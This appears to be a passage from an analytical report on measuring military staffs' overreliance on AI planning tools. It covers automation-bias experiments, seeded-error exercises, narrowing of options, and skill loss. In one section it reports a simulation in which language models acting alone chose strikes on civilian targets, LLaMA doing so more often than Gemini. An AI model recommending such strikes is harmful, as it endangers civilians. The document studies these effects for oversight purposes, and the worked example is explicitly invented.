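Planning software can log how often users accept its suggestions. A headquarters could collect this acceptance rate every day without knowing whether any of the suggestions were right, so the rate is a poor measure of whether staff accept wrong advice. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 95 per cent of them are right. Three staffs each accept 950 and reject 50. Their acceptance rates are identical, even if one staff rejected all 50 wrong recommendations and another accepted them all.

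| | Staff that rejects the 50 wrong ones | Staff that rejects 50 at random | Staff that rejects 50 right ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Overreliance rate | 0% | about 95% | 100% |
| Right advice rejected | 0% | about 5% | about 5% |

An acceptance rate of 95 per cent is ideal for the staff that rejects only the tool's mistakes, but the staff that rejects at random has the same rate without judging whether the advice is right. The override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject, also fails to distinguish between them. If a commander worried about rubber-stamping ordered officers to override at least 10 per cent of recommendations, even the perfect staff would have to reject 50 good ones.

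A sudden change in the acceptance rate can still be a reason to look closer. If it jumps from 80 to 99 per cent in a month when nobody has updated the software, officers may have stopped reading the advice, though only a comparison with known right answers can confirm that.

### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, made such a comparison in May 2025 with 236 future Army officers, cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Their task was target identification, which is much simpler than planning. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy.

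Each cadet did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft obscured. The cadet gave a first answer, usually received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right. They also described the source to cadets as either extensively tested or still being tested.

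The comparison group was 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. They had done the same task in a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

The main results cover only the five easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. Cadets switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 20 of 516 trials, or 3.9 per cent. Civilians did so in 143 of 1,592, or 9.0 per cent. Kahn and colleagues call this automation bias. The rate of algorithm aversion, their term for failing to follow right advice, was nearly the same in both groups, at 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians.

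The study's regression, however, puts automation bias at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, about twice the raw rates, because it used only trials in which the advice was wrong. The raw rate for cadets divides their 20 errors by 516 trials, which appear to be all the easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 of conditions is about 524). The advice was right in about half of those. Dividing the 20 errors by half of 516 gives 7.8 per cent, and the same calculation for civilians gives 18.0. The regression also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, which probably explains the small remaining gap.

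If an army had set a limit of 5 per cent for automation bias, the cadets would pass if the rate were calculated over all trials, but fail if it were calculated over only the trials with wrong advice. The all-trials rate also depends on how often the tool is wrong. A staff that accepted every error from a tool that is right 97 per cent of the time would score 3 per cent, and would look more careful than the cadets. The all-trials rate is still useful for measuring damage, because it gives the number of bad decisions per recommendation. But a threshold meant to detect inattention has to use only the wrong-advice trials.

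The aversion figure has a bigger problem, because it seems to count everyone who kept their first answer after right advice, including those whose first answer was already right. Cadets kept their first answer in 229 of the roughly 258 trials with right advice. They had been right 77 per cent of the time during practice, so most of them probably had no reason to switch. Since about half of all trials had right advice, the figure could not have gone much above 50 per cent in either group. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer, but they still conclude that people were more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice. The counts don't support that conclusion.

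The evidence that cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians is stronger, though the reason is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped. Cadets did know more about AI, but AI background did not predict automation bias in the regression. The civilians were also close to guessing. They were right 52 per cent of the time during practice, on a question with two possible answers, and a person who is guessing has little reason to resist advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so guessing can't easily explain all of it.

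Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they were told that the source had been extensively tested, while the civilians hardly reacted. Trusting tested sources more would be sensible in a headquarters, but it didn't help in the experiment because tested and untested sources were equally likely to be wrong.

A brigade can't take 8.3 per cent as normal for its own staff. The cadets were students, many of them years from a staff job, and they were judging shapes within seconds. The civilians answered three years earlier, before chatbots were in wide use. The experiment also didn't measure omission errors, the other half of automation bias, because participants couldn't revise their answers in rounds without a recommendation. In planning, omissions may well be the more common danger, since a missing task in an AI-drafted order doesn't contradict anything the officer can see.

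### Why another experiment found 80 per cent

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found much higher rates in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an obvious but wrong answer. In a well-known example that is not from their study, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

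In the first experiment, 238 of 359 participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. These participants opened the chatbot on slightly more than half the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny.

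| Study 1 | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, its answer right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, its answer wrong | 31.5% |

Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 per cent, even though half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their accuracy rose slightly, from 45.8 per cent to about 51 per cent, the average of 71.0 and 31.5. A headquarters that looked only at average results would conclude that the chatbot was helping and would miss how badly people handled its errors.

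The rates of 8 and 80 per cent differ partly because they measure different things. The West Point cadets had already answered before they saw the advice, so the researchers counted only those who changed a right answer to a wrong one. Shaw and Nave counted everyone who consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer, including many who would have given that answer anyway because it was the obvious one. Their rate also excludes people who never opened the chatbot. When they are included, people gave the chatbot's wrong answer on about 42 per cent of the questions for which it had one (79.8 per cent of the 52.8 per cent on which they consulted it).

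A rough calculation makes the two experiments comparable. If the people who consulted the chatbot would otherwise have been right 46 per cent of the time, like the group without it, wrong advice cut their accuracy to at most 20 per cent, misleading more than half of those who would have been right. If the cadets' first answers were right as often as in practice, only about a tenth of those who were right at first changed to a wrong answer. The gap shrinks from tenfold to about fivefold, so most of it still needs another explanation.

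The results may differ partly because of the kind of error involved. A cadet could look at the tail and see that the algorithm was wrong, whereas a puzzle-solver had to work out the sum to find the mistake, and the chatbot offered an explanation that made the work seem unnecessary. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment that fits this explanation. In it, 81 Australian trainee officers watched video clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, either right or wrong. The labels made no detectable difference, apparently because participants trusted their own eyes. This experiment also tested targeting decisions, but much of a staff's work is closer to the puzzles, because an officer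 can't see from a paragraph about fuel consumption that the figure is wrong.

Committing to an answer before seeing the advice probably helped the cadets too. The people in Shaw and Nave's experiments could ask the chatbot without first thinking about the question, and so can a busy planner.

Stakes may also matter. *Black Box Warfare*, a 2026 study of decisions to approve strikes, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers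 found no automation bias, but they were comparing two sources of advice, and participants could treat both alike while still approving too many bad strikes from each.

In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw calls the puzzle experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI. A brigade should therefore expect the rate at which its staff accept wrong advice to depend on the task, and should measure it separately for, say, road tables and enemy assessments.

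### Pay, feedback and trust

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave tried to get people to check the chatbot's answers more. They offered some of the 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after every question whether they were right. Among those who consulted the chatbot, the share who overrode its wrong answers rose from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2 per cent, up from 87.6), so they had become better at telling good advice from bad rather than just more suspicious.

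Most participants still accepted the wrong answers. Because the same people received both money and feedback, the experiment can't show which one helped. A headquarters would find the feedback hard to copy, because puzzle-solvers learned their result within seconds, while a staff learns whether its plan worked only after the operation and never finds out how a rejected plan would have done.

Asking officers how much they trust the software would be cheaper. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, did something similar with senior officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. In October 2023, the officers read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. The descriptions varied in nine features, such as precision, human control and civilian deaths.

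Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports usable answers from nearly 100 officers. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and machines shared control and 0.59 when the technology was fully autonomous. Trust was lowest, at 0.47, when the most civilians died. In a follow-up, Lushenko found that nearly 500 officer cadets at American universities were more willing than the senior officers to work with less accurate AI, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission.

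These preferences are sensible, but they come from questions about hypothetical technologies, many of them closer to weapons than to planning software. The officers received no advice, so the surveys can't provide an overreliance rate. The link between trust and behaviour is also uncertain. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often, but at West Point, attitudes to AI didn't predict automation bias. In an earlier article on this research, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) warned that officers may approve technologies they don't trust. A staff could therefore report falling trust in a survey while relying more on the software.

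### Accuracy and inattention

As the brigade's software improves, its officers will probably check it less. Kahn and colleagues infer that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. They cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with tools that were consistently very accurate than with tools whose accuracy varied.

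The review's comparison doesn't quite show that. A tool that varies between good and bad makes more errors than a constantly good one, and it also reminds people that errors happen. Either difference could keep users alert. The distinction matters because a headquarters wouldn't want to make its software worse, but it could remind officers that errors happen.

Less checking may also be reasonable when a tool is more accurate. In the model of checking, the 80 per cent tool made 200 errors per 1,000 recommendations, and the staff missed 100 of them. The 97 per cent tool would make only 30 errors. If its success led the staff to catch only a tenth of them, the overreliance rate would rise from 50 to 90 per cent, but the staff would miss only 27 errors. An alarm based on the overreliance rate alone would go off although fewer bad recommendations were getting through. The alarm would still be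 useful if the remaining errors were the most dangerous, or if an enemy had started to feed the software false data.

Rare errors also make the rate hard to measure. A staff that receives 20 recommendations a week from the better tool would get about 31 wrong ones in a year. It would know only about the errors that somebody noticed, so if officers stopped checking, the headquarters would record none.

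### Planting errors on purpose

An exercise controller can test whether staff catch wrong advice by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the software's output. Nobody has to wait for the tool to fail, and because the controller knows where each error is, the errors that everybody missed can still be counted.

Airports have used this method, called threat image projection, for more than two decades. Real bombs are so rare that supervisors can't judge baggage screeners by whether they catch them. The software therefore occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and the screener has to flag it as if it were real. A message then reveals that the weapon was artificial, whether or not the screener caught it, and the system records the result. Supervisors can compare detection rates over time and give extra training to screeners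 who miss too many.

A brigade could adapt it to a planning exercise as follows:

1. Planners from outside the staff run the software on the exercise scenario and correct its output until they agree that it is sound.
2. They introduce one mistake. For the river crossing, they could raise the bridge's load limit from 40 tonnes to 70, which would let tanks cross, and leave the true figure in the engineer report.
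3. Other planners confirm that an officer could find the mistake with the documents available, and that it would change the plan if nobody did.
4. The controller passes the altered output to the staff through the usual software, mixed with plenty of unaltered output.
5. Observers record whether anyone opens the engineer report, who objects, at which step, and what the staff does about it.
6. If the error is still there when the commander approves the order, it counts as missed. The controller reveals it and corrects it before any soldier drives a real tank onto a real bridge.

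Suppose the staff misses 14 of 40 seeded errors and wrongly objects to 8 of 160 sound items. Its overreliance rate is 35 per cent, and it rejects 5 per cent of right advice. These results could be used in the earlier formula as *d* = 0.65 and *r* = 0.05, though with only a few seeded errors, chance could greatly change the measured rate. Observers should also record how well the staff repairs the plan after it objects.

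The result is for a whole staff, which has more chances to catch a mistake than a cadet alone at a screen. If the intelligence officer overlooks the load limit, the engineer may notice it during the war game. But software can reduce the number of people who check. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, describes NASA flight-deck experiments in which some crews had electronic checklists with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, these crews followed them more often than crews with paper checklists did, and they talked to each other less before deciding. Observers in a headquarters could therefore count how often officers discuss the software's output before they accept it.

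Hay wants the Army to run experiments with AI at its combat training centres, where units fight realistic mock battles. The experiments could vary fatigue, stress and the way software presents its answers, such as ranked lists or confidence scores. Seeded errors would suit these experiments. For example, two staffs could receive the same wrong load limit, one after a night's sleep and the other after 48 hours awake.

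### Writing realistic errors for a plan

A gun in a suitcase is easy to recognize and its picture doesn't have to match anything else in the bag, whereas the parts of an operations order must be consistent. If the controller changes the load limit in one paragraph, the movement table and the engineer annex may still show the tanks taking another route, and an officer could notice the contradiction without checking any facts. Real software errors may spread through the whole document. To imitate them, the controller could change the input instead of the output, for example by having the software draft the order from an outdated engineer report. The staff would then have to notice that a newer report exists.

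Controllers could also reuse mistakes that the software has made. These are more realistic than invented ones, but somebody caught all of them, so they are probably easier to find than mistakes that nobody noticed.

Omissions are simpler to write. The controller can delete an implied task, such as bringing air defence forward to protect the bridge, and see whether anyone notices. This would measure the type of error that the West Point experiment left out. The scoring has to be strict, however, because an experienced officer may add the task from habit without noticing that the software left it out. That corrects the plan but doesn't show that anyone is checking the software.

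Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. In laboratory searches, people tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones, so regularly planting fake weapons both tests screeners and helps keep them alert. Officers who expect planted mistakes in an exercise will read more carefully than they do on an ordinary working day, so an overreliance rate of 35 per cent in the exercise probably understates the everyday rate. Airports partly avoid this problem by planting fake weapons during normal work, but a headquarters can't put false load limits into live orders. It could instead seed routine drafts, such as training schedules, that a controller must release before anyone uses them, although officers may read those less carefully than an attack plan.

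Some officers may respond by distrusting everything the software produces. That would lower the overreliance rate and look like success, so the brigade has to plot *r* beside that rate.

Errors of judgement are the hardest to seed because experts may disagree about whether they are errors. Suppose the software produces a plan that is good only if the enemy's reserve stays in the north. One expert may call that reckless and another a fair risk. If the controllers use only mistakes that every expert recognises, they will mostly test whether staff notice exceeded load limits, wrong timings and missing tasks. Staff could catch nearly all of those and still accept a bad assumption about what the enemy will do.

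## Measuring whether AI narrows the options considered

A staff could catch every seeded error, for an overreliance rate of zero, and still give its commander a poor choice of plans. If the fictional brigade's software proposes three sound plans that all cross the river at the bridge, the staff may never think of the ford two kilometres upstream or offer it to the commander as an alternative.

### How an option disappears

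Software can narrow the options long before anyone compares them. In mission analysis, it may do this by how it frames the problem. For example, a division may order a brigade to seize a bridge so that another brigade can cross the river. If the software's summary leaves out that purpose, the planners will look for ways to take the bridge and ignore other places to cross. The software may then propose the first course of action, and people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Later it may filter the options, for example by generating ten and showing only the three it ranks highest. Framing may matter most, since the Marine Corps students whom Chapa and Cantu surveyed used their language model mainly in mission analysis.

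Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, distinguishes filtering from automation bias in *The Triage Trap*. In his account, automation bias occurs when a commander sees several plausible targets but picks the wrong one after giving the system's recommendation too much weight. In the triage trap, the system shows only one target, so the commander never sees the alternatives and can only approve. By this test, the Patriot missile crews who helped shoot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 showed automation bias, because they had contrary evidence in front of them and gave it too little weight.

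The two problems need different remedies. Training officers to be sceptical helps them reject a bad recommendation, but they won't learn about the ford through scepticism alone. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to specify decisions for which a system must present competing hypotheses, alternatives or its uncertainty, even if that takes longer.

His examples come from targeting, where a commander may have only minutes. A planning staff has hours to notice a gap, but there are also more steps at which an option can drop out. The line between the two problems is also less clear in planning, because automation bias includes failing to act when the machine gives no alert. A staff that misses air defence at the bridge because the software left it out has made an omission error that any expert would recognise. But if the software leaves out the ford, the remaining plans may all be reasonable, and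 no expert could call the staff's answer wrong.

### Two exercises at the Army War College

In a wargame on 18 July 2025, researchers at the US Army War College watched a team anchor on an AI system's plan. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes the wargame, which focused on the Pacific and was part of a course for theatre army staffs. The team had Donovan, a planning system from Scale AI that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the players from using it because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. The team asked Donovan for solutions as soon as the organisers allowed it, during an early phase.

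Donovan's first recommendation looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. The team built on it and realised about 30 minutes into play that the plan could not work. Even then, one member defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay in changing the plan.

That remark shows automation bias, because the flaw was already plain to see. The preceding half-hour is better evidence of anchoring. The case also suggests that telling officers to wait before opening the tool isn't enough, because a team can wait without writing down its own plan.

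In the other exercise, on 1 July, officers on the basic course for Army strategists wrote US policy proposals in response to a Chinese cyber-attack. None of them mentioned Taiwan, and neither did Donovan. The facilitator remarked that students had tended to leave Taiwan out since it stopped being a popular news topic. Neither the scenario nor the student papers mentioned the island, so nothing in Donovan's input pointed to it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can't reason its way to a consideration that has no precedent in its data.

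The exercise doesn't support such a general conclusion. The students had the same blind spot, apparently for reasons unrelated to the software. Their final proposal was also far less aggressive than the machine's first recommendation, so they weren't simply following it. Wilcox and Metcalf don't report that anyone asked Donovan which regional interests the papers had missed. GPT-4o is also much weaker than the models that staffs use in late 2026.

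Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". It can show that trained planners sometimes anchor on a flawed machine plan and that a tool may fail to fill a gap in its users' thinking, but not how often either happens or whether a team without Donovan would have anchored just as firmly on a colleague's first idea.

### Several framings at US Forces Japan

A language model can also widen a staff's view of a problem. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026) describes how he and other planners at US Forces Japan used models to plan the command's transformation. They worked mainly on classified networks, where they used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet through Maven. The headquarters deals with military readiness, the alliance with Japan, policy and diplomacy, often all at once, and the planners wanted a clear account of its roles,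 missions and functions.

The models supplied one neat framing after another. Each organised the tasks well but failed somewhere, usually because it put one of the command's roles above the others. Since another framing took almost no effort to produce, the planners could generate several, find where each failed and ask why. In the end they recommended none of the framings and advised the commander to accept that the headquarters had three separate roles, each with its own missions and priorities.

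A staff that had asked for only one framing might have stopped at the first tidy document. Denzel warns that a model will smooth over the places where a problem doesn't fit doctrine, perhaps without anyone noticing. He wants staffs to present AI framings with an auditable analysis of where they fail. His is a participant's account, with no comparison to planning done without models. Still, it points to behaviour that a headquarters can count, such as how many framings a staff requested and how many it rejected for a stated reason. He also notes that some plans only appear distinct, so a simple count of options could mislead.

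### Whether language models make ideas more alike

In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that officers who use the same AI will lose the variety of thinking they need to recognise deception and surprise. They call this algorithmic monoculture. Their argument is theoretical, and the experiments that measured the effect used product ideas, stories and metaphors instead of military plans.

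Researchers usually use embeddings to measure how similar two texts are. A program turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to ideas for products that college students might buy. The average similarity between pairs of ideas was 0.221 for ideas from people and 0.414 for those GPT-4 produced without examples. At least 80 per cent of the gap remained after a language model reworded all the ideas, so most of it came from the ideas rather than their wording.

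GPT-4's ideas were also better on average, and seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth by customers' intention to buy. A single company might accept less variety in exchange for better ideas, and so might a brigade that needs one good plan. The loss of variety matters more to a whole army, because its enemy can learn the pattern in its plans.

Later models produced more diverse ideas. A pool of ideas from four companies' models had a diversity of 0.763 (one minus the average similarity), compared with 0.773 for people. But GPT-4o's diversity dropped from 0.679 when it listed many ideas together to 0.452 when researchers asked it for one idea in each of many separate sessions. Separate headquarters that each ask the same model for a plan are much like those separate sessions.

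People who work with AI also tend to produce more similar ideas. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) estimated that diversity fell by 0.86 standard deviations, but it pooled only six comparisons with 1,017 participants.

When people start using AI in their work seems to matter. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked 644 people to write metaphors, such as one for the messiest room they had lived in. Some worked alone, some received AI suggestions before they wrote, and some thought of a metaphor themselves and used AI only to help explain it. The researchers measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others on its topic.

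| Average similarity (lower means more varied) | Native English speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggests the metaphor | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI helps explain the writer's own metaphor | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Variety fell when AI supplied the ideas but barely fell when people did. Non-native speakers brought more variety than native speakers. This difference was no longer detectable when AI made the suggestions, but the direct test of whether AI had reduced it was inconclusive. NATO headquarters plan in English with officers from many countries, so they may have more variety to lose than a national staff.

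The first idea is a natural place to look for narrowing. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the first ideas of ten people covered 14.3 categories on average, against 8.7 for ten runs of a language model (an idea can evidently belong to more than one category). Experience with AI may not prevent narrowing. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people with more of it stayed closer to the AI's suggestions. Rewarding people for originality restored some of the variety, and in one of the paper's two studies it did so mainly through their own editing.

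Some experiments found that AI did not narrow the range of ideas, or that it widened it. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) had people write stories and scientific hypotheses with different kinds of AI help. Variety fell when AI wrote or finished the text. When AI only offered ideas and people had to write the answer, hypotheses were more varied than those written without AI, while stories were slightly less varied. Writers in Dong and Yakura's study could submit a suggestion unchanged, which may explain why AI ideas narrowed their work more.

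Nguyen and colleagues also give a formula for the diversity of a population in which a share *x* uses AI:

*D*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)²*D*ₕ + *x*²*D*ₐ + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*D*ₕₐ

*D*ₕ is the average difference between two pieces of unaided work, *D*ₐ the average difference between two pieces made with AI, and *D*ₕₐ the average difference between one of each. If *D*ₕₐ is larger than *D*ₕ, the first few users increase diversity, because the tool leads them to ideas that other people don't have. Diversity can then fall as more people use the tool. An army might therefore see more varied plans during a trial in a few headquarters, then less varied plans once everyone has the tool.

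Long tasks may leave more room for variety. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave two AI agents a research question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data, and ran each agent 20 times. The methods OpenAI's Codex chose were about as varied as the human teams', and Claude Code's were more varied. Military planning also involves dozens of linked choices, so it may resemble this task more closely than it resembles producing metaphors. But the agents could use varied methods and still reach similar conclusions. When the researchers told Claude Code to look for support for the hypothesis, the share of runs that reported support rose from 10 to 90 per cent, although its estimates barely changed. A staff that asks software to support the commander's favourite plan could get the same result.

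### Leanings in military advice

If a model tends to suggest certain kinds of action, a headquarters that uses only that model may never see the others. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which three language models chose actions for real or invented actors in different regions. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 selected an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Google's Gemini-2.5. A staff making the same request could therefore have received quite different options depending on which of the two models it used.

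The models in this experiment acted alone, with no staff to object, and newer models may lean differently. The leanings are also averages, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' foreign-policy recommendations differed widely and changed with the country they were advising. A headquarters would have to test its own model with many versions of the same question to find out which options it tends to leave out.

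### Four indicators and how to compute them

Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reported in March 2026 that there was "scant evidence" of the Pentagon monitoring AI's effects on its users. A brigade could start with a log of every option its staff considers, with a note of who or what proposed it first and why the staff dropped it. The log gives two indicators:

- The share of options first proposed by AI is the number that first appeared in the tool's output, divided by all the options considered.
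- The number of AI options rejected with reasons is a count of those the staff dropped and explained. Dividing it by all the AI options the staff dropped makes it comparable between exercises.

Two more require an exercise in which separate teams plan the same mission:

- The average similarity between teams is the sum of the similarity scores for every pair of teams, divided by the number of pairs. With *n* teams there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs.
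- The order effect is the average agreement with the tool's plan among teams that saw it first, minus the average agreement among teams that wrote their own plan before seeing it.

The brigade has to decide how to score similarity. Embeddings are quick, but two orders about the same bridge in the same five-paragraph format will score as similar even if their plans differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a well-known claim that language models all give similar answers, which had been made using a similarity of 0.8 as a sign of convergence. They found that when two answers to the same question expressed different ideas, the pair still exceeded 0.8 in 20 to 32 per cent of cases. All pairs of answers taken together exceeded it two to three times as often, so some convergence was real, but a headquarters that set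 an alarm at 0.8 would get many false alarms.

Wording can also converge while ideas stay varied. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, found that shared AI tools made programmers' entries in Kaggle data-science contests more alike in wording but not in approach. It is therefore safer to have officers record each team's main decisions and count how many match than to compare the plans' wording. If plans contain optional items, such as a feint or a smokescreen, the brigade could use Jaccard similarity, as Alizadeh and colleagues did for research methods. This measure divides the number of items two plans share by the number of different items found in either plan.

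### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented results, eight teams of planners work on the river crossing. The controller randomly assigns four teams to write a plan before seeing the software's output and four to see the output first. All eight teams receive the same three options. The table shows the option the software ranked highest and, for the teams that write first, the plan they wrote before seeing the output.

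| Plan | Route | Crossing | Time | Reserve | Feint | Decisions shared with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's top option | Forest | Bridge | Dawn | South | No | |
| People first, team 1 | Road | Bridge | Night | South | Yes | 2 |
| People first, team 2 | Forest | Bridge | Dawn | North | Yes | 3 |
| People first, team 3 | Helicopter | By air | Night | South | No | 2 |
| People first, team 4 | Road | Ford | Dawn | North | No | 2 |
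| Tool first, team 5 | Forest | Bridge | Dawn | South | No | 5 |
| Tool first, team 6 | Forest | Bridge | Dawn | South | Yes | 4 |
| Tool first, team 7 | Forest | Bridge | Night | South | No | 4 |
| Tool first, team 8 | Road | Bridge | Dawn | North | No | 3 |

Teams that thought through the problem before seeing the tool's plan matched the tool on 9 of 20 decisions (45 per cent). Chance, common training and the terrain can be expected to produce this much agreement. Teams that saw the tool's plan first matched it on 16 of 20 (80 per cent), so the order effect is 35 percentage points.

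Each group has six pairs of teams, and each pair can agree on up to five decisions, making 30 possible agreements. The people-first teams agreed on 8 (27 per cent) and the tool-first teams on 18 (60 per cent). The brigade can also calculate the effective number of routes, exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), where *p* is the share of teams that chose each route. Schaeffer and colleagues used this measure for metaphors. It equals 3 if three routes are equally popular. Here it is 2.8 for the people-first teams and 1.8 for the tool-first teams.

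Suppose the four tool-first teams, which received three AI options each, added four of their own in total. AI was then the first to propose 12 of the 16 options, or 75 per cent. Three teams adapted the tool's top option and the fourth used its own plan, so the teams dropped nine of the 12 AI options. They gave a specific reason for dropping three of those nine.

Eight teams is a small sample, but random assignment makes it possible to calculate how likely the result was to arise by chance. Only two of the 70 ways to divide eight teams into two groups of four would put the tool-first group's agreement as high as 80 per cent. If the order had made no difference, the chance of so large a gap in this direction would have been about 3 per cent. Real exercises would probably produce messier results and need more teams.

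### Where the indicators fail

Teams may produce similar plans because those plans are good. If the forest tracks are the best route, competent teams should converge on them, and a tool that helps them do so has improved their planning. Doctrine also makes plans similar, because officers learn the same method and the same tests of a workable plan. The people-first teams provide a baseline for both effects, since they had the same terrain and training, but they can't show whether the extra agreement is harmful. Outside planners would have to judge that by grading all eight plans without knowing which teams had seen the tool, and they may disagree because a planning problem has no single correct answer.

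After writing their own plans, the people-first teams could open the tool and revise them. If three of those teams switched to the forest tracks and explained what they had overlooked, the tool's route was probably better. If only the teams that started with the tool chose that route, anchoring would be the more likely explanation.

People also anchor on their own ideas, which complicates the order effect. A team that has spent two hours planning a route along the main road may reject a better one from the software, so the measure has to compare first drafts. The measure also depends on every team receiving the same output from the tool. In ordinary work, each team would write its own prompt and might receive a different plan, so the exercise could overstate how much a tool makes different headquarters plan alike.

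The share of options first proposed by AI is a poor measure of how varied the options are. A tool that starts by listing eight very different plans would produce a high share, but it might help the staff consider more options. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) found that teams with AI help listed 48 per cent more possible effects of a companion chatbot than teams without it, but found no gain for a more specialised system. The share can also be low when AI has had great influence. It would be zero if AI wrote the problem statement and officers then proposed every option within it. The log should therefore also record who first framed the problem.

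Counting the plans that staff reject with stated reasons is the easiest indicator to game. Officers who need a good score could ask the software for two weak plans and reject both with convincing reasons, or have the software write the reasons. Talbert proposes a one-sentence rationale before each strike but acknowledges that such checks can turn into ritual. An observer could sample the reasons and see whether each refers to something specific that the staff had checked, such as a shortage of bridging equipment.

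None of the four would have caught the missing Taiwan question, because neither the students nor Donovan raised it. The exercise's designers could list beforehand the options and considerations that a good staff might raise, then count how many reach the commander. In the worked example, the list would include the ford and the helicopter landing, neither of which any tool-first team chose. The log would show whether those teams had considered and rejected them or never thought of them. The list would still omit anything its author overlooked, and the author may have stopped thinking about Taiwan for the same reason as the students.

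## Measuring whether staff can still plan without AI

The exercises described so far all leave the AI tools running. To find out whether the fictional brigade could still write its river-crossing order if the enemy jammed the network, the headquarters has to switch the tools off and measure how well the staff plans without them.

### Losing a skill, never learning it, and losing the habit

Officers who fail the same planning test may need different training. Suppose three officers each fail to produce a road movement table without the software. The major wrote dozens of them before the brigade had AI but has forgotten how, and probably needs a short refresher. The captain arrived last year, has never written one, and needs to learn the method from the beginning. The colonel still knows the method but has stopped working things out by hand, gives up after ten minutes, and needs only to get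 back into the habit.

Junior officers train by doing routine staff work, so the captain's case matters most for the future of a staff. A captain who calculates march times for 20 exercises learns how long a tank company takes to clear a crossroads, and can later spot a plan that allows too little time. If software writes the tables, the brigade gets them sooner, but the captain misses that practice. William Barry and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, warn that handing thinking to AI may deprive staff officers of "routine opportunities" to exercise judgement. A division operations officer told them that when people or experience are short in a crisis, it is often easier "to edit than create". But an officer who has never created a plan may not know what to look for when editing one.

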